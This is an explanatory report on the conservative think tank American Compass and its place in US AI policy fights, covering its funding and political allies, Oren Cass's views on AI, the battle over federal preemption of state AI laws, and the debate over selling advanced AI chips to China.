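# American Compass in the conservative debate over AI policy

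## American Compass, its allies and its view of AI

American Compass is a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on trade, industry, labor and family policy. Oren Cass, formerly domestic policy director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, founded it in 2020 to argue against the free-market economics that Republicans had taken for granted since the Reagan years. It belongs to the New Right, the broad movement around Vice President JD Vance that rejects this consensus but is divided over AI. American Compass came to AI late, through its existing work on competition with China, the power of large companies, and the bargaining position of workers.

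Cass calls his target "market fundamentalism". In American Compass' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), he described it as a blind faith in markets that left Republicans with only tax cuts, deregulation and free trade to offer. In *Oren Cass*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Cass, 2026), he grants that Americans consume more than ever. But he argues that economists took consumption for the whole purpose of an economy and forgot what else people want from it, such as a steady job that supports a family, a hometown worth staying in, and industries the country can rely on. He dates his doubts to the Romney campaign, when he gave Romney a standard free-trade briefing and Romney asked what they were going to do about China.

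The resulting policies are unusual for the right. In a passage that American Compass reprints, The American Conservative listed several, including local content requirements, aggressive antitrust enforcement and a financial-transaction tax, and wrote that no conservative think tank would have considered them ten years earlier. These positions don't dictate a particular view of AI, but they are incompatible with the view that whatever the market does with AI must be fine.

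### Size and money

American Compass is small. Tax data in ProPublica's *American Compass Inc* show that its revenue fell from $1.6 million in 2020 to $1.0 million in 2022, when it spent $570,000 more than it raised, then reached $2.6 million in 2024. Its 2024 tax filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, reports 13 employees and about 186 members, the policy professionals it recruits to carry its ideas into other institutions. Cass is now chief economist, Abigail Ball is executive director and Chris Griswold is policy director. The 2024 board included Robert Lighthizer, President Trump's first-term trade representative, and Julius Krein, editor of the journal *American Affairs*. American Compass also answered "yes" to the filing's question about lobbying, but that question asks whether a group lobbied or had made a tax election about how the government measures lobbying, so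 the answer does not show that anyone lobbied on a particular bill.

Much of American Compass's money comes from foundations better known for supporting progressive causes. Pinpoint Policy Institute (2026), a free-market group hostile to Cass, counted $1.7 million in 2024 from the Hewlett Foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund and the Rockefeller Foundation, about 65 percent of that year's contributions. Hewlett alone gave $1.25 million and, by Pinpoint's account, pledged another $1.5 million in November 2025. The Hewlett Foundation's own grants database page, *American Compass*, confirms that it has funded the group, listing $250,000 in June 2021 for research on "alternatives to neoliberalism".

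No AI company appears among the seven grants to American Compass that Pinpoint lists for 2024. Six are for general operations, and Rockefeller's is for work on taxes. The list is limited evidence that American Compass receives no AI money, because operating grants can pay for AI work and charities of this type do not have to publish their donors' names. In his founder's letter for 2025, Cass also thanked a Corporate Council that helps fund the organization, without naming its members, and noted that the Teamsters union and the investment firm BlackRock had both sponsored the 2025 gala. *What AI Might Mean for Workers* brought Cass and Griswold together with Jack Clark, co-founder of the leading AI developer Anthropic, but nothing in these records connects that conversation to a donation.

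### Vance, Rubio and the senators

The tie to Vance is the best documented. On June 3, 2025, he and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke at American Compass's fifth-anniversary gala. In Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), Vance recalls that he may have first met Rubio in a conference room in Rubio's Senate office, with Cass and Michael Needham also there. Needham had sat on the American Compass board since 2020, and by 2025 he ran policy planning at Rubio's State Department. Vance also told his hosts that their work "really has influenced my thinking" and that of others in the administration. His own statement is some evidence of influence, although guests of honor tend to praise their hosts at such events, and he turned next to living standards, offshoring and energy. He can credit American Compass on economics and still disagree with it about whether Congress should override state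 AI laws.

Rubio's connection to American Compass also predates his present office. Its June 2025 anthology, *The New Conservatives*, includes an essay he wrote as a senator. In an article that American Compass excerpts, Politico described Vance and Rubio as two of the group's "primary political allies".

In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), American Compass claims that roughly three dozen people from its network took high-ranking government jobs early in 2025, including in the vice president's office and the White House science and technology office. "Network" is a broad term here, covering employees, board members and anyone in the membership group, so named cases are more informative. American Compass now lists three former officials as distinguished fellows: Jacob Reses, Vance's former chief of staff, who received an award at the 2025 gala; Gail Slater, the former head of antitrust at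 the Justice Department, who quoted Cass in her first antitrust address; and Stephen Miran, former chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers. They know how the administration works, but their move means that some of American Compass' best contacts no longer hold the offices that made them valuable.

American Compass's tie to Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator, bears most directly on AI. He gave the keynote, on AI, at its second gala on June 3, 2026, according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026). About 500 people attended, according to a press account that American Compass quotes, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke that evening. American Compass gave Hawley a platform and a sympathetic crowd, but the positions were his own. In *The American Covenant’s Answer to AI*, a First Things essay on the same theme, he describes how he came to sponsor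 the GUARD Act, a bill to protect children from AI companions that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved 22–0 in the spring of 2026. He mentions meeting bereaved parents and working with a bipartisan coalition, but does not mention American Compass.

American Compass's ties to other Republicans are less well documented. Todd Young of Indiana spoke to more than 100 congressional staffers at the 2025 launch of a policy collection that American Compass co-published. Jim Banks, Indiana's other senator and a figure in the fight over chip sales, does not appear in the *2025 Annual Report*. His absence proves little, since such reports are written to please donors, but it leaves no dated speech, event or staff move connecting him to the group, as there are for Vance and Hawley. In the House, NOTUS's *Why Foundations That Back Progressives Are Funding a Leading Conservative Think Tank* reports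 that a senior aide to Speaker Mike Johnson was at an American Compass weekend on Maryland's Eastern Shore one April.

### Between three camps

Republicans who argue about AI fall roughly into three groups. One group, the free-market right, consists of conservatives and libertarians who want light regulation and work at places such as the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute. Pethokoukis (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, illustrates this outlook in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, where he attributes calls to ban "superintelligence" to an aversion to the disruption that comes with market capitalism. American Compass exists to dispute this group's basic assumptions.

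The tech right consists of investors and executives allied with the Republican Party, such as David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, who want fast AI development and few rules. American Compass shares their enthusiasm for building things in America but not their view of what business should be free to do. Its 2025 framework on chip exports, "Stop Selling the Rope", calls for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China.

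American Compass fits most closely with the populist right, which includes Hawley and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. This group distrusts large technology companies and wants government to restrain them. Bannon has called American Compass "the cutting edge of populist economic and cultural thinking", a line Cass likes to quote. But Cass takes a milder position on AI than Hawley, who wants the law to stop it from replacing workers. Hawley opposes driverless trucks and would reserve some jobs, such as dispensing medication and arguing in court, for humans. Cass expects new technology to wipe out whole classes of work, as it has before, and asks what terms workers get in exchange.

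The clearest evidence that American Compass also has friends on the technology side is a book. Yu, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, collected 27 proposals for rebuilding American industry and science. American Compass published it in May 2025 with three partners: the Institute for Progress, the Foundation for American Innovation and the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation. Ball and Griswold were among the editors. Supporting statements came from a partner at Andreessen's venture firm a16z, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril and the head of defense at the data company Palantir, as well as from Senators Young and Bernie Moreno. (A note under the statements warns that they endorse no particular policy.)

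Cass wrote the book's chapter on taxes and Griswold the one on training workers, but other people wrote the chapters on AI. Tao Burga wrote about export controls for AI chips, and Tim Fist about "special compute zones", federal land where AI data centers would get faster environmental approval and priority for power equipment. Hawley, however, would forbid new data centers until their owners agree to supply their own power and protect household electricity rates. American Compass put its name on the book with Fist's chapter in 2025 and hosted Hawley in 2026. Such a wide coalition is useful for getting meetings, but it makes American Compass's own position hard to infer from its allies' views.

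The *Playbook* was also connected to the White House through Dean Ball, who was not on American Compass's staff. Ball wrote the chapter on critical minerals and had just become a senior AI adviser in the White House science office, according to the Washington Examiner's *A Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook for the US* (2025).

### How important does Cass think AI is?

For a long time, Cass was not very impressed by AI. In late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model was new, a reader sent him an AI-written tariff plan. It suggested that Chinese citizens would resent American tariffs less if the tariffs were calculated fairly enough. Cass thought this was a good imitation of technical rigor but showed no grasp of politics. AI "does math and writes code", he wrote in a commentary for American Compass, and the people who expected it to replace human judgment did not understand what judgment was. A few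 months later, when OpenAI's o3 had just come out, he told readers of American Compass that he remained "deeply underwhelmed". He saw AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. He argued that such technologies take years to get from the laboratory into ordinary use and decades to have their full effect, and that an economy needs a new one every so often just to keep growing at its usual pace.

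Ball publicly disagreed with Cass in a reply titled "Here's Why Oren Is Wrong About AI". American Compass recommends the reply on the page for its podcast episode *What the AI Debate Gets Wrong with Colin Kahl*, directly below a Cass essay called "Is It Interesting to Say That AI Isn't That Interesting?". In 2025 she also wrote in the *New York Post* about AI's encroachment on white-collar careers. Because the executive director has told the founder in print that he is wrong, American Compass has no house doctrine on how much AI matters, and a statement by either of them should count as that person's view.

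Cass's view has changed since then, though less than his tone. He was still the skeptic in American Compass' *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*, a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would end in human extinction. By February 2026, in his conversation with Bateman, he expected AI to have "dramatic effects throughout the economy". But he still argued that AI will spread slowly and that whether workers gain depends on the conditions it arrives in. The early Industrial Revolution was a disaster for workers until employment law caught up. If policy on trade, immigration and labor preserves workers' power, he thinks AI will be very beneficial, and better for the typical blue-collar worker than for the high-end knowledge worker.

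The conclusion is convenient for American Compass because it turns the organization's existing agenda into an AI agenda. It could also be correct, but it depends heavily on the word "slowly".

Cass's early doubts have held up unevenly. "Math and code" now understates what AI does in those two fields, since it has solved famous open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. That happened within about two years of his remark, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will take decades to matter, even if hospitals and factories change more slowly than software. His point about political judgment is harder to assess, because mathematical proofs don't test it. His claim that AI was having little effect on politics or public policy is out of date. He testified about the AI race with China to a House committee in January 2026, and five months later AI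 was the subject of the keynote at his own gala.

American Compass's output has shifted accordingly. A 2025 collection covered technology and workers. In *Welcome to WALL-E's World*, Brad Littlejohn, a program director at American Compass, describes his work for 2026 as a study of the "crisis of human competence" and the political economy of digital technology. By late November 2026 the newest title in American Compass's *Browse our library* was "What Compute Can't Buy", subtitled "Choosing what matters most before AI chooses for us", which suggests that the organization considers AI powerful.

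### Four grades of evidence for influence

Whether any of this has changed AI legislation is a separate question. "Influence" can refer to four grades of evidence, from weakest to strongest: access to lawmakers, ideas or wording that appear in bills, votes demonstrably changed, and enacted law. The 2025 fight over taxes, which Cass's founder's letter presents as a success, shows that there can be evidence of the weaker kinds without the stronger ones.

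American Compass has a great deal of access to lawmakers, through meetings, speeches, shared staff and returned phone calls. Asked how his team gets ideas to decision-makers, Cass wrote, "We just give them a call." Such access shows only that a lawmaker could have heard the argument.

Ideas or wording in a bill are better evidence of influence, especially when American Compass published first and the match is specific. One tax proposal split Republicans, and American Compass quotes *The Guardian* calling it the think tank's "brainchild". But timing can mislead. In March 2025 American Compass published a brief on critical minerals, and later that month Trump signed an executive order that addressed many of the same issues. Officials may have read the brief or may already have been drafting the order.

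More than a dozen Republican senators voted for an amendment to raise taxes on high incomes, and Cass counts this in his favor. The vote shows that they agreed with him, but some of them may have agreed without American Compass's influence. Showing that the group moved votes would require a legislator who changed position and a reason to think American Compass caused the change.

A think tank ultimately wants to get laws enacted, and on taxes Cass concedes that "we lost the battle" over the bill itself. Congress can also pass something American Compass supports for reasons that have nothing to do with the group, so a statute counts as its influence only if there is also evidence that American Compass supplied the text or changed votes.

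## Who should regulate AI: the fight over state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so the states have written most of the country's AI rules. Since May 2025, the White House and Republican leaders have tried several times to get Congress to override those rules, and other Republicans have joined Democrats to block these attempts. American Compass entered the dispute mainly through one employee, Brad Littlejohn, and a coalition he helped build.

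### The moratorium

Federal preemption is when Congress overrides state laws on a subject. Congress can do this because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. The first attempt to preempt state AI laws was a moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. According to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, it would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing any law aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could have passed it without Democratic votes.

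The free-market right supported the moratorium. Americans for Tax Reform argued that AI is plainly interstate and that no company could comply with fifty different sets of state rules. Neil Chilson, who led AI policy at the Abundance Institute in Utah, also supported the moratorium. Adam Thierer of R Street addressed the tension with conservatives' usual defense of the states against Washington, arguing that federalism leaves local matters to the states but puts Congress in charge of national markets. By the time Thierer testified to the House Judiciary Committee, the free-market right and the tech right were sharing legal arguments. He cited his own essay on "the proper understanding of American federalism" and a paper on the Constitution's Commerce Clause from Andreessen's firm, a16z.

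Vance and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, supported federal preemption of state AI laws. Vance argued that preemption was needed to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. Vance, American Compass's most powerful ally, therefore disagreed with Littlejohn about preemption.

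The Heritage Foundation, a prominent conservative think tank in Washington, opposed the moratorium. In a Heritage commentary, *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, Cochrane (2025) focused on the phrase "automated decision systems", which was broad enough to cover the software that picks what a teenager sees next on TikTok. At least twelve states required parental consent or age checks for minors on such platforms, and a company could have argued that the moratorium blocked those laws. Cochrane also cited Vance's call, at a summit in Paris, for AI policies that make workers more productive and reward them with higher wages. Cochrane thought this was nearly impossible without the states.

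Senate supporters kept rewriting the provision to win votes. According to LawAI, they renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted "generally applicable" laws, cut it from ten years to five and tied it to new federal broadband money. At the end of June, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's Senate sponsor, agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later, saying that Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before it blocked state laws.

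On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. Blackburn sponsored the amendment with Susan Collins of Maine and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, as Gage notes in *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics. The margin overstates opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to strike it once he had lost.

### One rulebook or fifty?

The case for a single national rulebook is strongest for the design of large general-purpose models. A developer sells the same model in every state, so one large, strict state can in effect set the rule for the whole country. Cochrane accepted part of this argument. He complained that California and Colorado were imposing European-style regulation that hurt small companies and open-source developers, and he suggested that Congress narrowly preempt such laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) named national security as an obvious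 place for Congress to start, but judged universal preemption "likely unnecessary for now".

The moratorium would have removed state laws and put nothing in their place, so arguments for a uniform national standard did not really support it. Those arguments support a federal law with rules of its own, which is much harder to write.

The case for the states is strongest where they have acted and Congress hasn't. Cochrane's examples include Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from unauthorized AI copies of their voices, and a Utah law that requires companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI. Laws like these can differ from state to state without forcing anyone to build fifty versions of a model. They also let legislators see what works before Congress sets one national rule. The drawback is that some states will write bad laws, and companies based elsewhere will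 have to comply with them.

In *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Hodges and Cochrane of Heritage suggested a compromise based on voluntary "AI charters", modeled on how American companies choose a state to incorporate in. A developer would apply for a charter from the federal government or a state. If it met that government's conditions on matters such as child safety and transparency, it would get some protection from lawsuits, and other states could not impose conflicting rules on the issues the charter covered. If Elon Musk's xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, for instance, California could not add stricter rules on those issues.

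Companies might shop for the most lenient state, so Hodges and Cochrane propose a federal minimum that every charter would have to meet. The plan's effect would then depend almost entirely on how high Congress sets that minimum, which Republicans had already failed to agree on.

### The defense bill and the White House

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the NDAA, the annual defense bill. By November 17, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the bill, and Trump publicly backed it the next day, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report from the liberal Center for American Progress. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes plans for a multimillion-dollar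 advertising campaign for a federal standard by Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI companies and investors, including Andreessen.

Hawley, Bannon and several Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, fought the plan, as did most Democrats. In early December, House leaders left preemption out of the bill. Their position was weaker than in the summer because a defense bill needs sixty votes in the Senate, more than Republicans had.

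Trump then acted without Congress. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order he signed on December 11, 2025, put pressure on states instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. It also directed Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a national law that would leave certain state laws in place, including those on child safety.

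Shortly before the order, Sacks had tried to reassure conservatives that preemption would leave general child-protection laws standing and would not force any town to accept a data center. The administration's actions in the states made this harder to believe. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet that Heritage founded, reported that the White House had tried at least twice to block state bills on AI and child safety, one in Utah and one in Florida. Both are Republican states, which doesn't fit well with the explanation that preemption was aimed at progressive states.

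On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations that paired preemption with measures for children. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) called them "light-touch" and predicted that they would not satisfy people who wanted strong rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a more modest bargain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their draft Great American AI Act would set up a national framework and preempt state laws for three years, though one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concluded that preemption could not pass without a deal between the parties. Bullis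 (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September.

### What Hawley wants instead

Hawley's main proposal would give Washington more power over AI than the White House wants, though he is sometimes taken for a defender of states' rights. He introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for the most advanced systems, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to give the department information about a system when asked, and could not release the system until they had complied. Developers who broke these rules would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

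The tests would check for dangers such as a system escaping human control or an enemy turning it into a weapon. The department would use the results to recommend permanent federal oversight to Congress. Under the bill, the department would also consider options including nationalization if superintelligence looks likely. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

This is very far from what R Street wants. Thierer wrote a book in favor of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may release a new technology unless someone can show that it will do serious harm. Hawley would put the burden of proof on the developer, at least for the largest systems. His bill is also a kind of national rulebook, so he and Sacks disagree mostly about what the federal rules should require. Because of its computing threshold, the bill would not cover many of the products that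 worry parents, such as companion chatbots built on smaller models. Hawley addresses those chatbots separately in the GUARD Act.

### "No preemption without protection"

Littlejohn recounts the coalition's history in *Fighting for a Better Future*, a post on his own newsletter. The coalition began in the summer of 2025 as a group chat on the messaging app Signal, where at most a few dozen conservatives organized against the moratorium. After the Senate vote they kept talking and added allies. In early September they met as what Littlejohn was then calling the "Conservative AI Policy Coalition" and agreed on the slogan "no preemption without protection". The slogan meant that Congress could override state AI laws only if it passed strong protections of its own for families, workers and communities. Until then the coalition would push for state laws, such as age limits on AI companions.

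The coalition then became an organization, the Alliance for a Better Future, which launched on March 23, 2026, three days after the White House published its recommendations. Its chairman is Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur and campaigner for children's online safety. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, was health secretary of Virginia under Governor Glenn Youngkin. Littlejohn chairs the policy council, which has representatives from nine organizations. The alliance's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) names five of them: Heritage, the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project. The group planned to spend at least $10 million in its first year on lobbying, advertising and public education.

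It also published a poll in which likely voters preferred, by 77 percent to 13, a candidate who wanted safeguards to one who said that any restriction on AI would let China get ahead. That is good evidence that people want rules of some kind. But the losing candidate in the question opposed all restrictions, a position that even the White House doesn't hold, and the pollsters did not ask whether Congress or the states should write the rules.

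American Compass had a limited role in the campaign against unconditional preemption. The launch announcement identifies Littlejohn as "of American Compass", and he calls American Compass his "day job" and says it was "very generous in its support" of this work, so it gave the campaign staff time. But neither his post nor the announcement records American Compass itself taking a position on preemption, and it is not among the five member groups named. Littlejohn also doesn't say when he joined its staff, so his work on the Signal group in the summer of 2025 can't simply be credited to American Compass.

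The two organizations share people and an outlook. American Compass' *Our Mission* lists Yusuf Mahmood of the Alliance for a Better Future under technology, along with Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies. In June, Griswold (2026) presented to the Senate Judiciary Committee Cass's argument that people need more from an economy than consumption. Someone who accepts that argument will probably be skeptical of the moratorium, but it is too general to settle how far Congress should override the states.

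"Teaching to the Tech", a brief from American Compass, makes a proposal on AI in schools. States and school districts run most of American education, so the case for local control is easier to make here than in other areas of AI policy. The Alliance for a Better Future has also addressed AI in schools, and wants companies to design classroom technology for "real education, not engagement".

### Who stopped preemption?

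Littlejohn claims that members of the Signal group played a "non-trivial role" in the 99–1 vote. This could well be true, since a few dozen well-connected people can matter in a fight that lasts a few weeks. But Littlejohn belonged to the group, was announcing a new organization when he made the claim, and names no senator whose vote the group changed.

The evidence for Blackburn's role is much stronger. She made a deal that might have saved the moratorium, then withdrew from it, and the moratorium collapsed within about a day. Her reason was that Congress must protect people before it preempts the states, which was essentially the coalition's later slogan. She gave that reason two months before the September meeting, so the idea was already in circulation, and its appearance in later proposals can't be traced to Littlejohn's group.

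Blackburn also acted amid broad opposition to the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had signed a letter against it, and more than 290 state legislators opposed it. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop it. Republican senators could justify voting against their own leaders by pointing to fellow conservatives who were defending laws they had signed or enforced. Child-safety groups supplied the most powerful examples, especially from parents whose children had died after talking to chatbots. Bannon attacked the moratorium on his program *War Room* and made it politically risky for Republicans to be seen siding with technology companies. It's hard to say how much each of these mattered to Blackburn, but all of them were public, large or both, unlike the small, private Signal group.

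Littlejohn's coalition has a somewhat stronger claim to credit in the NDAA fight, because by then it had agreed on a position and started to organize around it. But the need for Democratic votes in the Senate might have defeated the plan anyway. That need also explains why the proposals softened from a ten-year ban with no federal rules to a three-year ban within a bipartisan framework. American Compass can fairly say that one of its staff helped give conservatives a common position on preemption, but nothing on record shows that he or the organization changed the outcome of either vote.

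### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Leading the Future's industry-funded network entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them, according to the November edition of Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and is funded largely by Anthropic, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

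Republicans who favor AI rules did not do well either. The Washington Examiner reported in *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* that Public First Action had announced $15 million to support Republicans who backed guardrails, including Hawley. But most of the Republican candidates that the network supported in the midterms lost, while its Democrats won. Neither result shows much about voters' views on AI, because Democrats gained more than forty House seats and would have beaten many of these candidates anyway. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local votes on data centers, which are better evidence of public opinion because party labels were not on the ballot.

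Gage's guide also lists an "Alliance for a Better Future" as a "pro-AI group backing Republicans" and an ally of Leading the Future. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) calls it a "conservative AI group". This is very probably Littlejohn's coalition, which has the same name and politics and had announced that it would spend heavily in 2026. But the match is not certain, because neither Gage nor White identifies the people who run the group.

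If it is the same group, "pro-AI" is a misleading description and "ally" is probably wrong. The Alliance calls itself "pro-innovation", and Kelly has written that the country should get the best out of AI while keeping children safe. But it was founded to fight the agenda that Leading the Future pays to promote. Its choice of candidates also fits that purpose in at least one case. It spent $810,000 on Susan Collins, who had co-sponsored the amendment that killed the moratorium. (A different organization, Alliance for the Future, did support the moratorium, as it explained in *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI*, and the names are easy to confuse.)

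One advertisement does support Gage's reading. According to White, the Alliance's advertisement in Kansas promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". That is an odd message from a group that wants more regulation, and it suggests that in a general election the Alliance put helping Republicans ahead of its argument about AI. Despite the spending, Collins lost, as did the Alliance's candidates in Michigan, Iowa and Kansas.

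The new Congress is unlikely to pass anything like the 2025 moratorium. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Trump can still veto a bill he considers too strict, so a national law would need terms that both he and the Democrats can accept. Those terms could easily include the kind of protections Littlejohn's coalition demanded, but Democrats will have more say over them than any conservative think tank.

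## Selling AI chips to China

American Compass has a much clearer position on chips than on state AI laws. In a policy paper, it called for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. In testimony to Congress and a letter to House leaders, it has since backed bills that would tighten the rules but stop short of a complete ban. It openly disagrees with the Trump administration, which has loosened some export controls, the federal rules that forbid certain sales abroad and require a license for others.

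### "Stop Selling the Rope"

American Compass probably published "Stop Selling the Rope: Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook" at the end of October 2025 or in November. The paper cites a post from October 23 and describes the administration's policy as unsettled "as of October 2025".

Developers need chips to train an AI model and more chips to run it for users, so a country's supply of chips limits how much AI its companies and armed forces can use. American Compass cites an estimate that the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, or "compute", and China 14 percent. It argues that no sale to a Chinese company is purely civilian, because Beijing's policy of "Military-Civil Fusion" gives the army access to commercial technology.

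American companies make far more AI chips than China does. China made about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected it to make only 250,000 to 300,000 of the best model, the 910C, in 2026, because Chinese companies could not get enough of the fast memory the chips need. American companies, which rely mostly on factories in Taiwan, produced the equivalent of about 18 million 910Cs in 2025, more than twenty times China's output. The 18 million figure came from a then-unpublished estimate by the Institute for Progress, American Compass's partner on the *Playbook*.

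American Compass compares chips with industries that the United States has lost. In 2000 the Clinton White House promised that trade would let Americans help build China's information networks. American Compass argues that Chinese companies instead acquired the technology, learned to make it themselves, and used subsidies to drive out foreign competitors. By its figures, China now has more than 80 percent of the world market for solar panels, 75 percent of lithium-ion battery production and 90 percent of rare-earth processing.

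The comparison with solar panels works better for chipmaking machines than for chips. A Chinese factory can use a Dutch lithography machine to make chips, but buying a finished Nvidia processor doesn't teach a company how to make one. American Compass's objection to selling finished chips is that they would serve as a "bridge" that keeps Chinese AI companies competitive until Huawei catches up. That could be true regardless of what happened with solar panels.

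The paper makes five recommendations. The first two are to ban selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The chip ban would cover Nvidia's H100 and H200 and would also stop Chinese companies from renting such chips remotely in other countries' data centers. American Compass also recommends more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, a requirement that controlled chips and machines report their location, and a secure channel for whistleblowers.

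### Cass quotes Trump to Congress

In December 2025 the administration reversed course and announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to China. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that under a rule issued the following January, the Commerce Department would judge export applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, and the Treasury would collect a 25 percent tariff. The rule capped shipments at half of each chip's American sales, which still allowed nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice as many as China's own factories were likely to make in 2026.

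Cass testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 14, 2026. He began with what he called his primary message, that advanced compute is essential and that "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" is a matter of national security. He then said he had copied that message word for word from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. He called the administration's stated policy "exactly correct" but said the administration had "inexplicably reversed course" under the influence of business executives, and he asked Congress to intervene.

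Quoting the administration's own plan let Republicans oppose Trump's decision to license the H200 while defending his stated policy of denying China computing power. The quotation was fair, since it's hard to do both. But the administration was already inconsistent when it published the plan, because it lifted its own ban on selling the H20 that same month.

Cass also praised the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to give Congress a say over chip sales. He had already endorsed it in a December 19 press release from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), saying, "This is how America First policy looks."

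In a *Washington Post* op-ed, Cass offered evidence that export controls work. Since October 2022, when the Biden administration first banned exports of AI chips to China, the American share of AI computing power had risen from 51 to 74 percent and China's had fallen from 33 to 14 percent. Not all of this shift was due to the controls, because American companies also spent enormous sums on data centers during those years.

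### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, made the main argument for selling. He thought a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, whereas having Chinese AI run on American chips would give Washington some leverage. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, also quotes him warning of a developing world that runs on Huawei hardware and DeepSeek models within five years. Howell adds that controls encourage foreign companies to "design out" American parts, which puts their products beyond the reach of American rules.

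The free-market right agrees with Sacks here. Americans for Prosperity's *GAIN or Lose act?* points out that a new chip costs billions to develop but relatively little to produce, so foreign sales help pay for the next generation. The group also cites research finding that patenting in technologies related to the restricted goods rose 65 percent after controls took effect.

Patents are evidence that Chinese companies are trying harder, but not that they can make enough good chips. Huawei's problems in 2025 were scarce memory and a high defect rate, and controls on chipmaking equipment make both harder to fix. So the two bans in American Compass's paper depend on each other. If Washington banned chip sales but still allowed equipment sales, it would give Chinese companies both a strong reason and the means to replace Nvidia.

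Beijing's behavior also counts against Sacks's position. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chip. Khawam writes that they later approved some H200 purchases but reportedly required companies to buy domestic chips as well. A Chinese industry official said the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". China is evidently pursuing its own chips whether or not Nvidia can sell there, although a ban could make it try harder.

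The two sides disagree about whether chips are in short supply. American Compass argues that chipmakers can't keep up with demand, so some sales to China take capacity away from the United States. Howell calls this a nonexistent problem and quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips". The following month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that "everything's sold out".

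More recent evidence suggests that China is further behind in chips than in models. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former official who favors a ban, that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones. Smuggling may be part of the reason. According to reports in 2026, the developers of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, trained it on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China. If so, Kimi K3 is evidence that the export controls have serious gaps, not that China can manage without Nvidia.

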